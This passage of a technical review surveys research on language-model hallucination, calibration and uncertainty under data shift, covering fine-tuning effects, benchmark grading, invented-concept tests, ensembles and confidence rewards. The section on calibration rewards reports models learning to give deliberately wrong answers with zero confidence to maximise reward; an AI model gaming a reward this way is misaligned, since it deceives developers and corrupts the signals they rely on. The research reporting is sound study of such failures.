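The proof and the experiments are compatible if the effect of an unfamiliar input depends on the direction in which it differs from the training data. Making an animal heavier strengthens the feature that the weight-based classifier uses, so confidence rises. Blurring or rotating a photo replaces patterns that the weights respond to strongly with patterns that they respond to weakly, so the signal shrinks and the biases largely determine the output. The theorem would still apply if the blurred photo's pixel values were multiplied by a large enough factor, since the signal would grow while the biases stayed the same. Real photos have a limited range of pixel values, so most never reach that scale.

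Neither team set out to test this explanation, but it fits the exceptions they found. In the experiments by Kang and colleagues, the signal grew in the cases where outputs moved away from the constant guess. The CIFAR-10 network tested by Hein and colleagues had an average confidence of 95% on its own test photos, 80% on photos of house numbers and 83% on noise. When they searched near each noise image for a version that raised confidence, the average reached 100%. Confidence therefore fell on ordinary unfamiliar images but rose when images were changed to suit the network's weights. Even on the ordinary unfamiliar images, confidence stayed far above the 10% that a constant guess would have on ten equally common classes.

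Rocha and colleagues offer a different explanation. They expect outputs to diverge when a network predicts an unbounded number from a few inputs and has no normalisation, and to settle near a constant otherwise. These factors probably matter, but they don't explain why image classifiers, which output probabilities and have thousands of inputs, can also assign a probability near 1 to one class when given noise.

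Near-certainty and drift both occur after ordinary training, so neither is evidence that penalties make models rigid. The drift can still be a form of excessive invariance. If a network gives almost the same probabilities for a sketch of a dog and a sketch of a chair, its output doesn't reflect a difference that people can easily see. Giving two photos the same output is reasonable, however, if blur has made them indistinguishable.

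Developers can also use the drift by choosing a loss whose best constant guess is cautious. Kang and colleagues tried this on a task with a reward of 1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. As the photos became noisier, a network trained to predict the reward for each action therefore drifted towards predicting −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so it abstained more often. A standard classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training data.

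### Unfamiliar examples in fine-tuning

Language models also have default answers, and the unfamiliar examples in their fine-tuning data can determine them. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, call a question unfamiliar if the model does badly on it before fine-tuning, even with a few sample questions and answers in the prompt. The model is unlikely to work out the answers to such questions during fine-tuning, but it can still lower its loss by learning what those answers usually look like. The researchers predicted that it would later give the same "blind guess" on other unfamiliar questions.

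They tested this with Llama 2 7B, a model from Meta, on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In a second, the answers to familiar questions were spread the same way, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. If a model can't tell which answer is right, spreading its probability evenly over all four letters gives a loss of 2 bits per question. When the answer is always B or C, splitting the probability evenly between those two gives a loss of only 1 bit. Both fine-tuned models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained on the first set approached 25% for each letter, and the model trained on the second approached 50% for B and 50% for C.

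In an experiment with trivia questions, researchers trained a model on data in which "I don't know" replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions. The less familiar a test question was, the more often this model answered "I don't know", whereas a model trained on the real answers gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. A third model was trained with just as many "I don't know" labels, but on randomly chosen questions, and it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. To teach a model when to abstain, the examples of abstention therefore have to be attached to questions that it can't answer.

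Reinforcement learning gave similar results. The reward was 2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. Abstaining was given a reward of −3 in one version and 0 in another. A random guess among four options has an expected reward of 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. On unfamiliar questions, the model penalized for abstaining guessed randomly, while the model with no penalty increasingly abstained. When abstaining has a reward of 0, answering has a higher expected reward only if the chance of being right is above 60%.

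The penalty on abstaining narrowed the model's outputs by discouraging "I don't know" on the questions where it was the most useful response. The penalty on wrong answers did not have this effect when abstaining carried no penalty. A penalty's effect depends on how each response's reward compares with the rewards for the alternatives.

Reward models also rated unfamiliar responses as correct if the unfamiliar examples in their training data were all correct responses, and as false if those examples were all false. Kang and colleagues found that overrating responses did more harm than underrating them when they used the scores for further training.

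All of these results come from one fairly small model released in 2023. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 8B in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, but measured forgetting instead of default answers. They fine-tuned each model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not. In the smallest model, accuracy on other known facts rose to 93% while the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed high when the training data contained only known facts.

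New facts learned in fine-tuning seem to interfere with the model's stored representations of similar things. After learning that an invented city called "Bergadena" was in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the place had a random identifier such as "Loc_fcfb42", the model forgot almost nothing, even with a million new facts. If the cause were a general habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds of name should have led to similar damage. Interference doesn't contradict the blind-guess explanation, which concerns questions that the model could never answer.

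The researchers also compared two ways to restrict fine-tuning. When they froze most of the weights and updated only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, the model kept 93% accuracy on known facts but learned only 1% of the new ones. When they instead penalised changes in the model's output probabilities relative to an earlier version, it kept 91% accuracy on known facts and learned almost as many new ones as usual.

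### Facts that appear only once

Many facts are missing from a language model after pretraining, however well it is fine-tuned. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that models begin to give confident wrong answers about people missing from their training data at the same time as they learn about the people in it, although they are less confident about the missing people. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower limit on how often a base model, which has had only pretraining, must make such errors.

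The limit applies to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. Suppose a toy corpus contains 20 statements of people's birthdays: eight about Einstein, five about Curie, three about Turing, and one each about four little-known people. The Good–Turing estimate gives the probability that the next statement will be about someone new:

people mentioned exactly once / all statements = 4 / 20 = 20%

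This is reasonable because if each statement is removed in turn, the other 19 still mention the same person when it was about Einstein, Curie or Turing, but not when it was about one of the other four people. So 4 of the 20 statements would have been about someone new, and the next statement should be about someone new roughly as often. The model may well have memorised the four birthdays it saw once, but they matter here because they indicate how many people the corpus has missed. Feldman's argument for memorising rare examples uses once-seen examples in a similar way.

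Kalai and colleagues turn this estimate into an error rate by using the language model as a classifier. The classifier sorts a mixture of statements, half with true birthdays and half with random wrong ones, and accepts a statement if the language model gives it a high enough probability. For a person missing from the corpus, the true date looks no more likely than any other, so the classifier rejects it. If 20% of the true statements are about such people, the classifier wrongly rejects that 20%, which is 10% of the whole mixture. They proved that the model's error rate when generating text is at least twice this misclassification rate, minus some corrections, which puts the lower bound at roughly 20%.

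With the corrections, the result for arbitrary facts is:

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. The formula holds with at least 99% probability. For 100 million birthday statements, 20% of them about people mentioned only once, it gives an error rate of at least 18% minus δ. For the toy corpus, the third term is about 12, so the formula gives no useful limit.

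A model can avoid these errors by being badly calibrated. One that answers every question with "I don't know" never states anything false, but it predicts ordinary text very poorly. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if the total probability a model gives its more likely statements is too high or too low, adjusting it lowers the loss. Later training can change this, so the formula doesn't show that finished chatbots must make things up. For example, a system that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database and otherwise abstained would never make anything up.

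Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that bad calibration helps a model avoid false statements only if it stops the model from producing anything new. In their version of the theory, a model that gives any probability to statements outside its training data will, with high probability, produce false ones, and more data alone does not prevent this. The result assumes that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. These assumptions fit strangers' birthdays fairly well, but not arithmetic, because a model that has learned to add can correctly state many sums it has never seen.

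### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that false answers survive later training partly because of how developers test models. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so a model never gains by abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined scored answers this way.

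"Why Language Models Hallucinate" suggests including a confidence threshold, t, in a test's instructions. A correct answer would earn 1 point, a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points, and abstaining would score 0. With t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 95% sure of its answer can expect to gain 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points by answering, while one that is 80% sure can expect to lose 1 point and should abstain.

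Right-or-wrong grading has the same effect as the penalty on abstaining in the reinforcement-learning experiment, because any guess scores at least as well as "I don't know". If developers select or train models for their scores on such tests, models will tend to stop saying "I don't know", even when it would be useful. The mathematics of this incentive is simple, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in real models comes from grading.

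### Questions about things that do not exist

Invented concepts are a convenient way to test how models handle missing knowledge, because any answer that treats the concept as real is wrong. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created 62,411 of them, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", by recombining parts of real terms and names. They kept only those that never appeared in a collection of web pages, books and other text containing more than 2.3 trillion tokens. Some may still exist elsewhere, but probably very few.

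They then asked 21 models about the concepts, six of them on the full set and the rest on smaller samples. Some questions were about whether the concept existed. Others presupposed that it did and were about what it meant, when it began or where it took place. Another language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and its judgements agreed well with people's on a sample of 120 responses. The hallucination rate is the share of responses that were not abstentions.

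Across the six models, the average rate on the full set was 16.2% for questions about existence and 33.4% for questions about meaning. Overall rates varied much more between models, from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. The table shows rates on a sample of invented terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it begin? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
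| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2.4% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 43.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9.4% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.7% | 33.2% | 20.9% | 19.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% | 2.3% | 15.8% |

For some models, the two columns differ widely. GPT-OSS 20B almost always recognised that a term was invented when asked whether it existed, but when asked what the terms meant, it explained 41% of them. Its errors therefore can't all come from failing to detect unfamiliar terms. The wording of the question must also affect whether the model uses its ability to detect them.

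Larger models were not consistently better. In the Qwen 3 family, rates mostly fell with size up to 14 billion parameters, then rose at 32 billion, from 10.0% to 33.4% for questions about when invented events and other named things began. Specialised training had mixed effects. A medical version of Gemma 3 4B had a rate of 47% on invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general version, but a legal model based on Mistral 7B did worse than the original on invented legal terms, with a rate of 90% compared with 64%.

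A low rate can just mean that a model abstains often. The three models that abstained most on invented concepts, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on common real ones. A model that explains every term and a model that declines every question both have excessive invariance, because neither responds to the difference between real and invented concepts. Many of the models were somewhat selective, abstaining much more often on invented concepts than on common ones.

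Abstaining responses were not always reliable either. When Jung and Gonen checked 64 of them by hand, 17.2% contained false information about something related.

Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention on the benchmark's invented concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with abstention on rare real concepts and only 0.322 with abstention on common ones. Low abstention on invented concepts is therefore a reason to distrust a model's answers about obscure diseases or minor historical events.

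The newest models in the test, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS 20B, date from 2025, so these rates can't be assumed to hold for current frontier models. Chatbots with web search may also do better. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots often abstained when a search returned no results, though this helps less when a search on a rare topic returns a few results, or when privacy rules out a search.

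### Surprise within a prompt

A model with fixed weights can still respond to surprising input. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this in Llama 3.1 70B. They gave the model some text and recorded its probabilities for the next token. They then added one token, ranging from the most likely to very unlikely, and recorded the entropy of the model's probabilities for the token after that. Only the added token differed between trials, so any difference in entropy was a response to it.

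More surprising tokens led to higher entropy, and the relationship was roughly linear:

relative change in entropy ≈ a × (surprise − previous entropy) / previous entropy + b

Since entropy is expected surprise, the fraction measures how much more surprising the token was than the model expected. If the entropy was 2 bits, a token with 2 bits of surprise gives a fraction of 0, and one with 6 bits gives a fraction of 2. The slope, a, was similar in the base model and the chat version of Llama. The constant, b, was close to zero for ordinary web text but strongly negative at the start of a chat response, where entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

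The researchers also found a pattern of internal activity that tracked how surprising the latest token was. Shifting the activity towards the pattern for high surprise raised the entropy of the output, and shifting it towards low surprise lowered the entropy. This is good evidence that the model's internal measure of surprise helps cause the change in its outputs.

These results suggest that preference training and reinforcement learning may not permanently remove a model's variety. The chat version's outputs were extremely narrow on its own responses, with a median entropy of about 0.03 bits per token, but it still spread its probabilities on ordinary web text, where the median was 2.5 bits. Its probabilities also spread out when a response departed from its plan. When asked to think of a food, the chat version usually settled on a topic before writing the first word. If the researchers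 started its answer with a different food, entropy was higher through the rest of the response.

The rise in entropy after a surprising token lasts only while that token is in the prompt, and it doesn't guarantee that the model will abstain when it should. In Jung and Gonen's tests, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model explained the meaning of 51% of the invented terms.

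## Calibration and uncertainty estimates when the data shift

A model's uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs is useful only if it rises about as fast as the model's error rate. When the data shift, accuracy usually falls faster than confidence, so calibration gets worse. Penalizing high confidence can reduce this miscalibration, while reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers tends to increase it.

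### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of poor calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (bin's share of predictions) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

For example, a classifier might label 1,000 pet photos with these results:

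| Bin | Photos | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 200 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| Medium confidence | 300 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| High confidence | 500 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.050 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.075. The classifier is underconfident in the first bin and overconfident in the other two, but ECE treats both kinds of gap alike.

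A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence is informative. This classifier gets 75.5% of the photos right, so if it reported 75.5% confidence for every photo, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Researchers often report AUROC as well, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Another measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

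### Calibration on increasingly distorted data

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under increasing shift. The researchers trained image classifiers on clean photos and tested them on photos with 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths. They also tested models of text and of clicks on online adverts. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the shift grew, whichever method they used, and good calibration on clean data usually didn't carry over to shifted data.

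One of the methods was temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single number, T. Developers choose T after training to give the best probabilities on held-out data. If a two-class classifier's logit for "dog" is 4 higher than its logit for "cat", it gives "dog" a probability of 98%. With T = 2, the difference shrinks to 2 and the probability to 88%. The order of the classes stays the same, so the correction never changes which label the classifier chooses.

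Temperature scaling is weak under shift because T reflects only the held-out data. Suppose a classifier is 90% confident and 80% accurate on clean photos, and developers choose a T that lowers its confidence to 80%. If fog then cuts accuracy to 50% but confidence only to 70%, the classifier is overconfident again, and the developers could not have learned from the clean photos how much larger T should have been. In experiments by Ovadia and colleagues, temperature scaling worked well under slight distortion, but ECE rose sharply as the distortion grew. On the advert data, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score under shift than no correction.

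Deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights, did best overall. The ensembles had ten networks, though five gave most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong shift than ordinary ones, so the ensembles' advantage didn't come simply from having more weights. The exception was MNIST, where a method that learns a probability distribution for every weight was the least accurate on clean digits but the best under strong shift. That method proved hard to use on larger problems.

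### Newer image models

Some later models stay better calibrated under shift. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that calibration error still generally rose with shift, but less in larger models and in some newer architectures, such as vision transformers.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three recent image models with three older ones and found that a moderate natural shift improved the recent models' calibration but worsened that of the older models. On ordinary ImageNet photos, the recent models were more accurate but underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for an older vision transformer. On ImageNet-V2, a separate test set with a moderate natural shift, the recent models' ECE fell by between 0.022 and 0.037, while the older models' rose by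 between 0.016 and 0.051.

The recent models' calibration improved on unfamiliar photos because they had been underconfident on familiar ones. Shift generally raised confidence relative to accuracy in both generations, which offset that underconfidence. For example, a model that is 75% confident and 85% accurate on familiar photos might be 71% confident and 72% accurate on shifted ones. Its calibration error would fall from 0.10 to 0.01 because its accuracy dropped closer to its confidence. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the recent models became suitably cautious on unfamiliar photos.

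A correction that removes the underconfidence also removes this protection. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on ordinary photos from 0.094 to 0.016, but on the most heavily distorted photos it raised the ECE of another recent model, EVA, by 0.034. Results on ImageNet may not apply to other kinds of images. On four sets of medical images, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whether the models were recent or not.

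Satellite images show the older pattern. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that a model's ECE on cloudy images was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. Ensembles reduced the error, but it remained large.

The broadest evidence on natural shifts comes from Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 models on eight tasks, with shifts such as new medical scanners, different ways of staining tissue and new geographic locations. Among probabilities with no later correction, the best calibrated under shift came from models trained with two penalties on confidence at once:

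- Label smoothing replaces the target of 1 for the correct class with a slightly lower number and spreads the rest over all the classes. With ten classes and a typical setting, the targets are 0.955 for the correct class and 0.005 for each of the others.
- Entropy regularisation favours spread-out probabilities, like the entropy bonus in reinforcement learning.

These penalties were unnecessary when developers corrected the probabilities after training. For single models, the most effective correction used a calibration set that included a few images unrelated to the task, such as close-ups of textures. But methods that improved calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar data.

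*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) describes a training method that gave lower expected calibration error (ECE) than most alternatives at every strength of distortion on two image datasets.

### Two sources of an ensemble's uncertainty

An ensemble's members provide information that their average hides. Researchers often split the entropy of the average prediction into two parts:

total entropy = average entropy of the members + disagreement

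Disagreement here is the difference between the other two quantities. It is zero if all members give the same probabilities. The table shows two ensembles that both give "dog" a probability of 0.5.

| Members' probabilities for "dog" | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Half 0.99, half 0.01 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |

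In the first ensemble, every member's prediction is uncertain, perhaps because the photo is too dark. Researchers usually read this as aleatoric uncertainty. In the second, every member makes a nearly certain prediction, but the predictions conflict because the members have learned different rules. That suggests epistemic uncertainty, because more training photos of this kind could show which rule is right.

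In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) describe deep ensembles as the gold standard for uncertainty estimates. They also stress that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention. Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric depends on the type of model and its inputs. The dark photo might stop being ambiguous if the classifier also received the animal's weight.

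The second ensemble also shows why averaging helps under shift. Training makes the members agree on familiar photos, but on other inputs their random starting weights can lead them to different answers. Each member is 99% confident, but because they disagree, the ensemble is only 50% confident. In the text experiment by Ovadia and colleagues, ensembles were the only method whose entropy was consistently higher on unfamiliar topics than on familiar ones.

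### When disagreement misleads

The members of an ensemble can agree on a wrong answer because they share the same training data, including its gaps. On Waterbirds, for example, they may all rely on the background. Their agreement therefore doesn't prove that a prediction is correct, though high disagreement is a good reason for caution. To detect errors that all the members make, developers need other evidence, such as labelled examples of the rare group.

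Averaging can also make an ensemble underconfident, even when its members are well calibrated, because it tends to lower confidence and raise accuracy. Roschewitz and colleagues cite Rahaman and Thiery (2021), who found that ensembles aren't always better calibrated than their members. Somewhat lower confidence is useful under shift, which may be why Roschewitz and colleagues got better results there when they calibrated the members before averaging than when they calibrated the ensemble afterwards.

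Another concern is that ensemble members might disagree less as models grow. Large networks trained on the same data could learn nearly the same function, and members fine-tuned from one pretrained model start with the same features. They would then agree more without being more accurate. How much this happens is unclear. In experiments by Roschewitz and colleagues, ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models (large models pretrained on broad data) had the best calibration overall. Ensembling therefore still helps with pretrained image models, although part of that result comes from the members being better calibrated to begin with. Developers could preserve some disagreement by starting from different pretrained models.

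A model can classify an unusual input correctly, such as a photo of an exotic cat breed that still looks like a cat. Developers may therefore need one score to predict errors and another to detect unfamiliar inputs.

### Scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs

An OOD score is a number that a program computes for each input in order to flag the unfamiliar ones. The simplest is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of the most likely class. The program flags inputs for which this is low. The energy score uses the logits z directly:

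energy = −ln Σ exp(z_k)

Higher energy suggests a less familiar input. Suppose the logits for "dog" and "cat" are 8 and 4 for one photo, and 2 and −2 for another. The classifier gives "dog" a probability of 98% for both, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But the first photo has an energy of about −8 and the second about −2, which suggests the second is less familiar. Kang and colleagues found that many unfamiliar photos produce a weak signal inside a network. The energy score can reflect this when the probabilities don't.

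Both scores fail if an unfamiliar input produces a stronger signal than familiar inputs do. The classifier that separates cats from dogs by weight gives a 500 kg horse a score of 246 in favour of "dog". If its logit for "cat" is always 0, the horse's energy is −246, which makes the horse look more familiar than any real dog.

No single score is best for everything. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) compared many scores on convolutional networks and a vision transformer. Scores based on class probabilities were best at identifying the classifier's own mistakes on familiar kinds of photo. Under stronger shifts, scores based on the geometry of the network's internal features did better on the convolutional networks. Similarly, *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) reports that Xia and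 Bouganis found many scores that beat maximum softmax at detecting unfamiliar inputs but are worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on familiar inputs.

Maximum softmax can also flag valid inputs as unfamiliar. If a classifier has separate classes for huskies and malamutes, it might give a clear photo of a husky 45% for "husky" and 40% for "malamute". The maximum is low because the two breeds look alike, and the photo may be ordinary. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite this as a likely reason the score works poorly on datasets with many similar classes. Using the largest logit instead raised AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images by more than 0.10 in some earlier tests.

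### Training for low confidence on stand-in data

Developers can also train a classifier to be unsure about unfamiliar inputs. In outlier exposure, they collect images from outside the task, which stand in for the unfamiliar inputs that the classifier might meet later. The loss has two parts:

loss = average over real examples of [−ln p_correct] + λ × average over stand-ins of [−(1/K) Σ ln p_k]

K is the number of classes and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The second part is smallest when every class has a probability of 1/K. With ten classes and base-2 logarithms, it is 3.3 bits when the probabilities are equal and 6.0 bits when one class has 91% and the other nine have 1% each. For a stand-in, the gradient with respect to each logit is proportional to p_k − 1/K, so training lowers the 91% probability and raises the others until all are equal.

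This method penalizes confidence only on the stand-ins, so its value depends on whether the network also becomes less confident on other unfamiliar inputs. Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this on several kinds of image in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*. The table shows average confidence for two networks, one trained on CIFAR-10 and one on CIFAR-100, with and without outlier exposure. On unfamiliar images, the ideal would be 10% for the CIFAR-10 network and 1% for the CIFAR-100 network.

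| Test images | CIFAR-10 network: ordinary / exposure | CIFAR-100 network: ordinary / exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar test photos | 98.0% / 96.8% | 83.0% / 84.0% |
| Noise | 85.6% / 10.1% | 92.2% / 1.1% |
| House numbers | 84.2% / 55.8% | 48.3% / 52.6% |
| Textures | 86.3% / 67.7% | 57.4% / 60.7% |
| The other CIFAR dataset | 86.0% / 80.9% | 56.3% / 65.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 98.9% / 91.2% | 86.5% / 67.4% |

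Outlier exposure almost eliminated overconfidence on plain noise. On CIFAR-10 it helped only slightly with photos of similar objects and with noise that an attacker had altered. On CIFAR-100 it raised confidence on three of the unfamiliar datasets. A good result on noise is therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle photos of an unknown animal.

The choice of stand-ins matters a lot. Tang and colleagues made theirs by blending pairs of training images that lie close together in a compressed representation but differ sharply. Training on these blends cut the CIFAR-10 network's confidence to 13.2% on house numbers and 26.4% on altered noise, but only to 64.8% on CIFAR-100 photos. The network's error on familiar photos rose from 5.8% to 7.5%, compared with 6.8% for outlier exposure. For the network trained on CIFAR-100, error rose from 23.0% to 27.7%.

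It remains unclear whether such training makes models too cautious on inputs that are rare but valid. Average confidence on familiar photos hardly changed in these tests, but the average could hide a large drop on rare kinds. If rare kinds made up 2% of the photos and confidence on them dropped from 90% to 50%, the overall average would fall by only 0.8 percentage points, less than the 1.2 points in the CIFAR-10 column. The risk is greatest when stand-ins resemble the rare cases. If the pet classifier has three training photos of hairless cats and 300 stand-in photos of other hairless animals, training may teach it to be unsure whenever an animal is hairless. Developers can check for this by measuring confidence and accuracy separately on rare valid examples. If a system abstains below a certain confidence, excessive caution would make it answer less often on those examples, even when its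 most likely label is correct.

### Overconfidence in language models after post-training

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence from the probabilities of its answer tokens, or by asking the model how likely its answer is to be right. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, used both methods on six open-weight models, before and after the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. On multiple-choice questions, this training raised average accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but raised average expected calibration error (ECE) from about 0.06 to 0.19. Putting the questions in the chat format raised ECE further, to 0.22.

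The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own. The researchers placed the same answer in either the model's part of the conversation or the user's, then asked whether it was correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in the model's part, depending on how they asked. Moving it to the user's part reduced ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average. That improvement may be smaller in ordinary use, because the test covered all four options for every question, and three of them were wrong. Almost anything that lowered confidence would therefore have improved the score.

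The reason for this bias isn't known. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues think it plausible that conversational models learn to stick to their earlier answers. They also cite Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models often favour confident responses whether or not they are correct. That could explain general overconfidence, but not directly why the same answer gets different ratings in the two positions.

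Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness can make overconfidence worse. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO. The model's average confidence, calculated from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A version of expected calibration error that counts only overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The researchers didn't report confidence on wrong answers separately, but the variance of confidence fell to about 0.001, so no more than about 3% of all answers can have had a confidence below 0.8. Most of the wrong answers must therefore have had high confidence too.

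Nothing in the reward prevents overconfidence. A model earns the same reward for a correct answer whether it gave that answer a probability of 60% or 99%, but at 99% it earns the reward more often. Training therefore keeps raising the probability of answers that succeed, and on a new problem the model may be just as certain of an answer that fails. Ma and colleagues also proved that, if a model is already overconfident and is more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones, an update that improves accuracy conflicts with one that improves calibration.

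To fix this, they have the model state its confidence after answering. They reward the reasoning and answer for correctness, and separately reward the stated confidence for calibration. This cut average ECE on five maths tests from 0.435 in the original model to 0.128, with accuracy about as high as under ordinary GRPO.

It is hard to judge from developers' reports how far current frontier models have this fault. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, looked at reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

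### Rewards for calibrated confidence

A badly designed calibration reward can teach a model to give wrong answers on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, studied rewards that depend on both the answer and the stated confidence, c. One family is:

- 1 − k(1 − c)² for a right answer
- −kc² for a wrong answer

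If the model has a probability p of being right and reports p as its confidence, its expected reward is p − kp(1 − p). With p = 0.3, this is 0.09 when k = 1 and −0.12 when k = 2. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, so with k = 2 the model does better by answering that way whenever p is below 0.5.

Qwen 2.5 3B was trained on questions about a set of documents, some of which had been removed. Its accuracy on the hardest questions was 21.0% when the reward covered only correctness, 20.3% with k = 1 and 9.6% with k = 2. Setting k = 2 also reduced accuracy to almost zero on a difficult maths dataset, but did no noticeable harm on an easier one. Late in training, some models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

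Tan and colleagues also compared eight rewards that don't encourage deliberate mistakes. The correctness-only reward produced the most overconfident models, and in most experiments the others ranked roughly as the theory predicted. Their main results come from models tested on the same kind of data they were trained on, so these results don't settle whether good calibration carries over to new tasks.

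Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *CALIBER*. The model states its confidence twice, once before reasoning and once after answering. The target for the first statement should be the share of the model's attempts at the problem that succeed, and the target for the second should be whether that particular answer is correct. If two of eight attempts are right, the first target is 0.25 for all eight, and the second is 1 for the two right answers and 0 for the other six.

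Models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters were trained on maths problems with numerical answers, then tested on GPQA, which covers advanced science, and on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, which test factual knowledge. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of the confidence the models stated after answering.

| Test | Model size | Before this training | Correctness-only reward | CALIBER |
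|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 7B | 0.208 | 0.211 | 0.028 |
| Maths | 30B | 0.137 | 0.162 | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 7B | 0.419 | 0.609 | 0.093 |
| GPQA | 30B | 0.248 | 0.400 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 7B | 0.276 | 0.317 | 0.082 |
| TriviaQA | 30B | 0.298 | 0.418 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 7B | 0.720 | 0.789 | 0.296 |
| SimpleQA | 30B | 0.887 | 0.942 | 0.399 |

Training on maths for correctness alone made the models more overconfident about science and trivia, while calibration training on maths made them much less overconfident. But even with CALIBER, both models remained badly overconfident on SimpleQA, where they were right only about 5% of the time.

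Part of the improvement came from lowering confidence in general. On GPQA, the smaller model's ECE fell by more than three quarters, but its AUROC was 0.584 before training and 0.585 with CALIBER, so its confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The larger model's AUROC on GPQA rose from 0.626 to 0.731, and both models' AUROC rose on TriviaQA.

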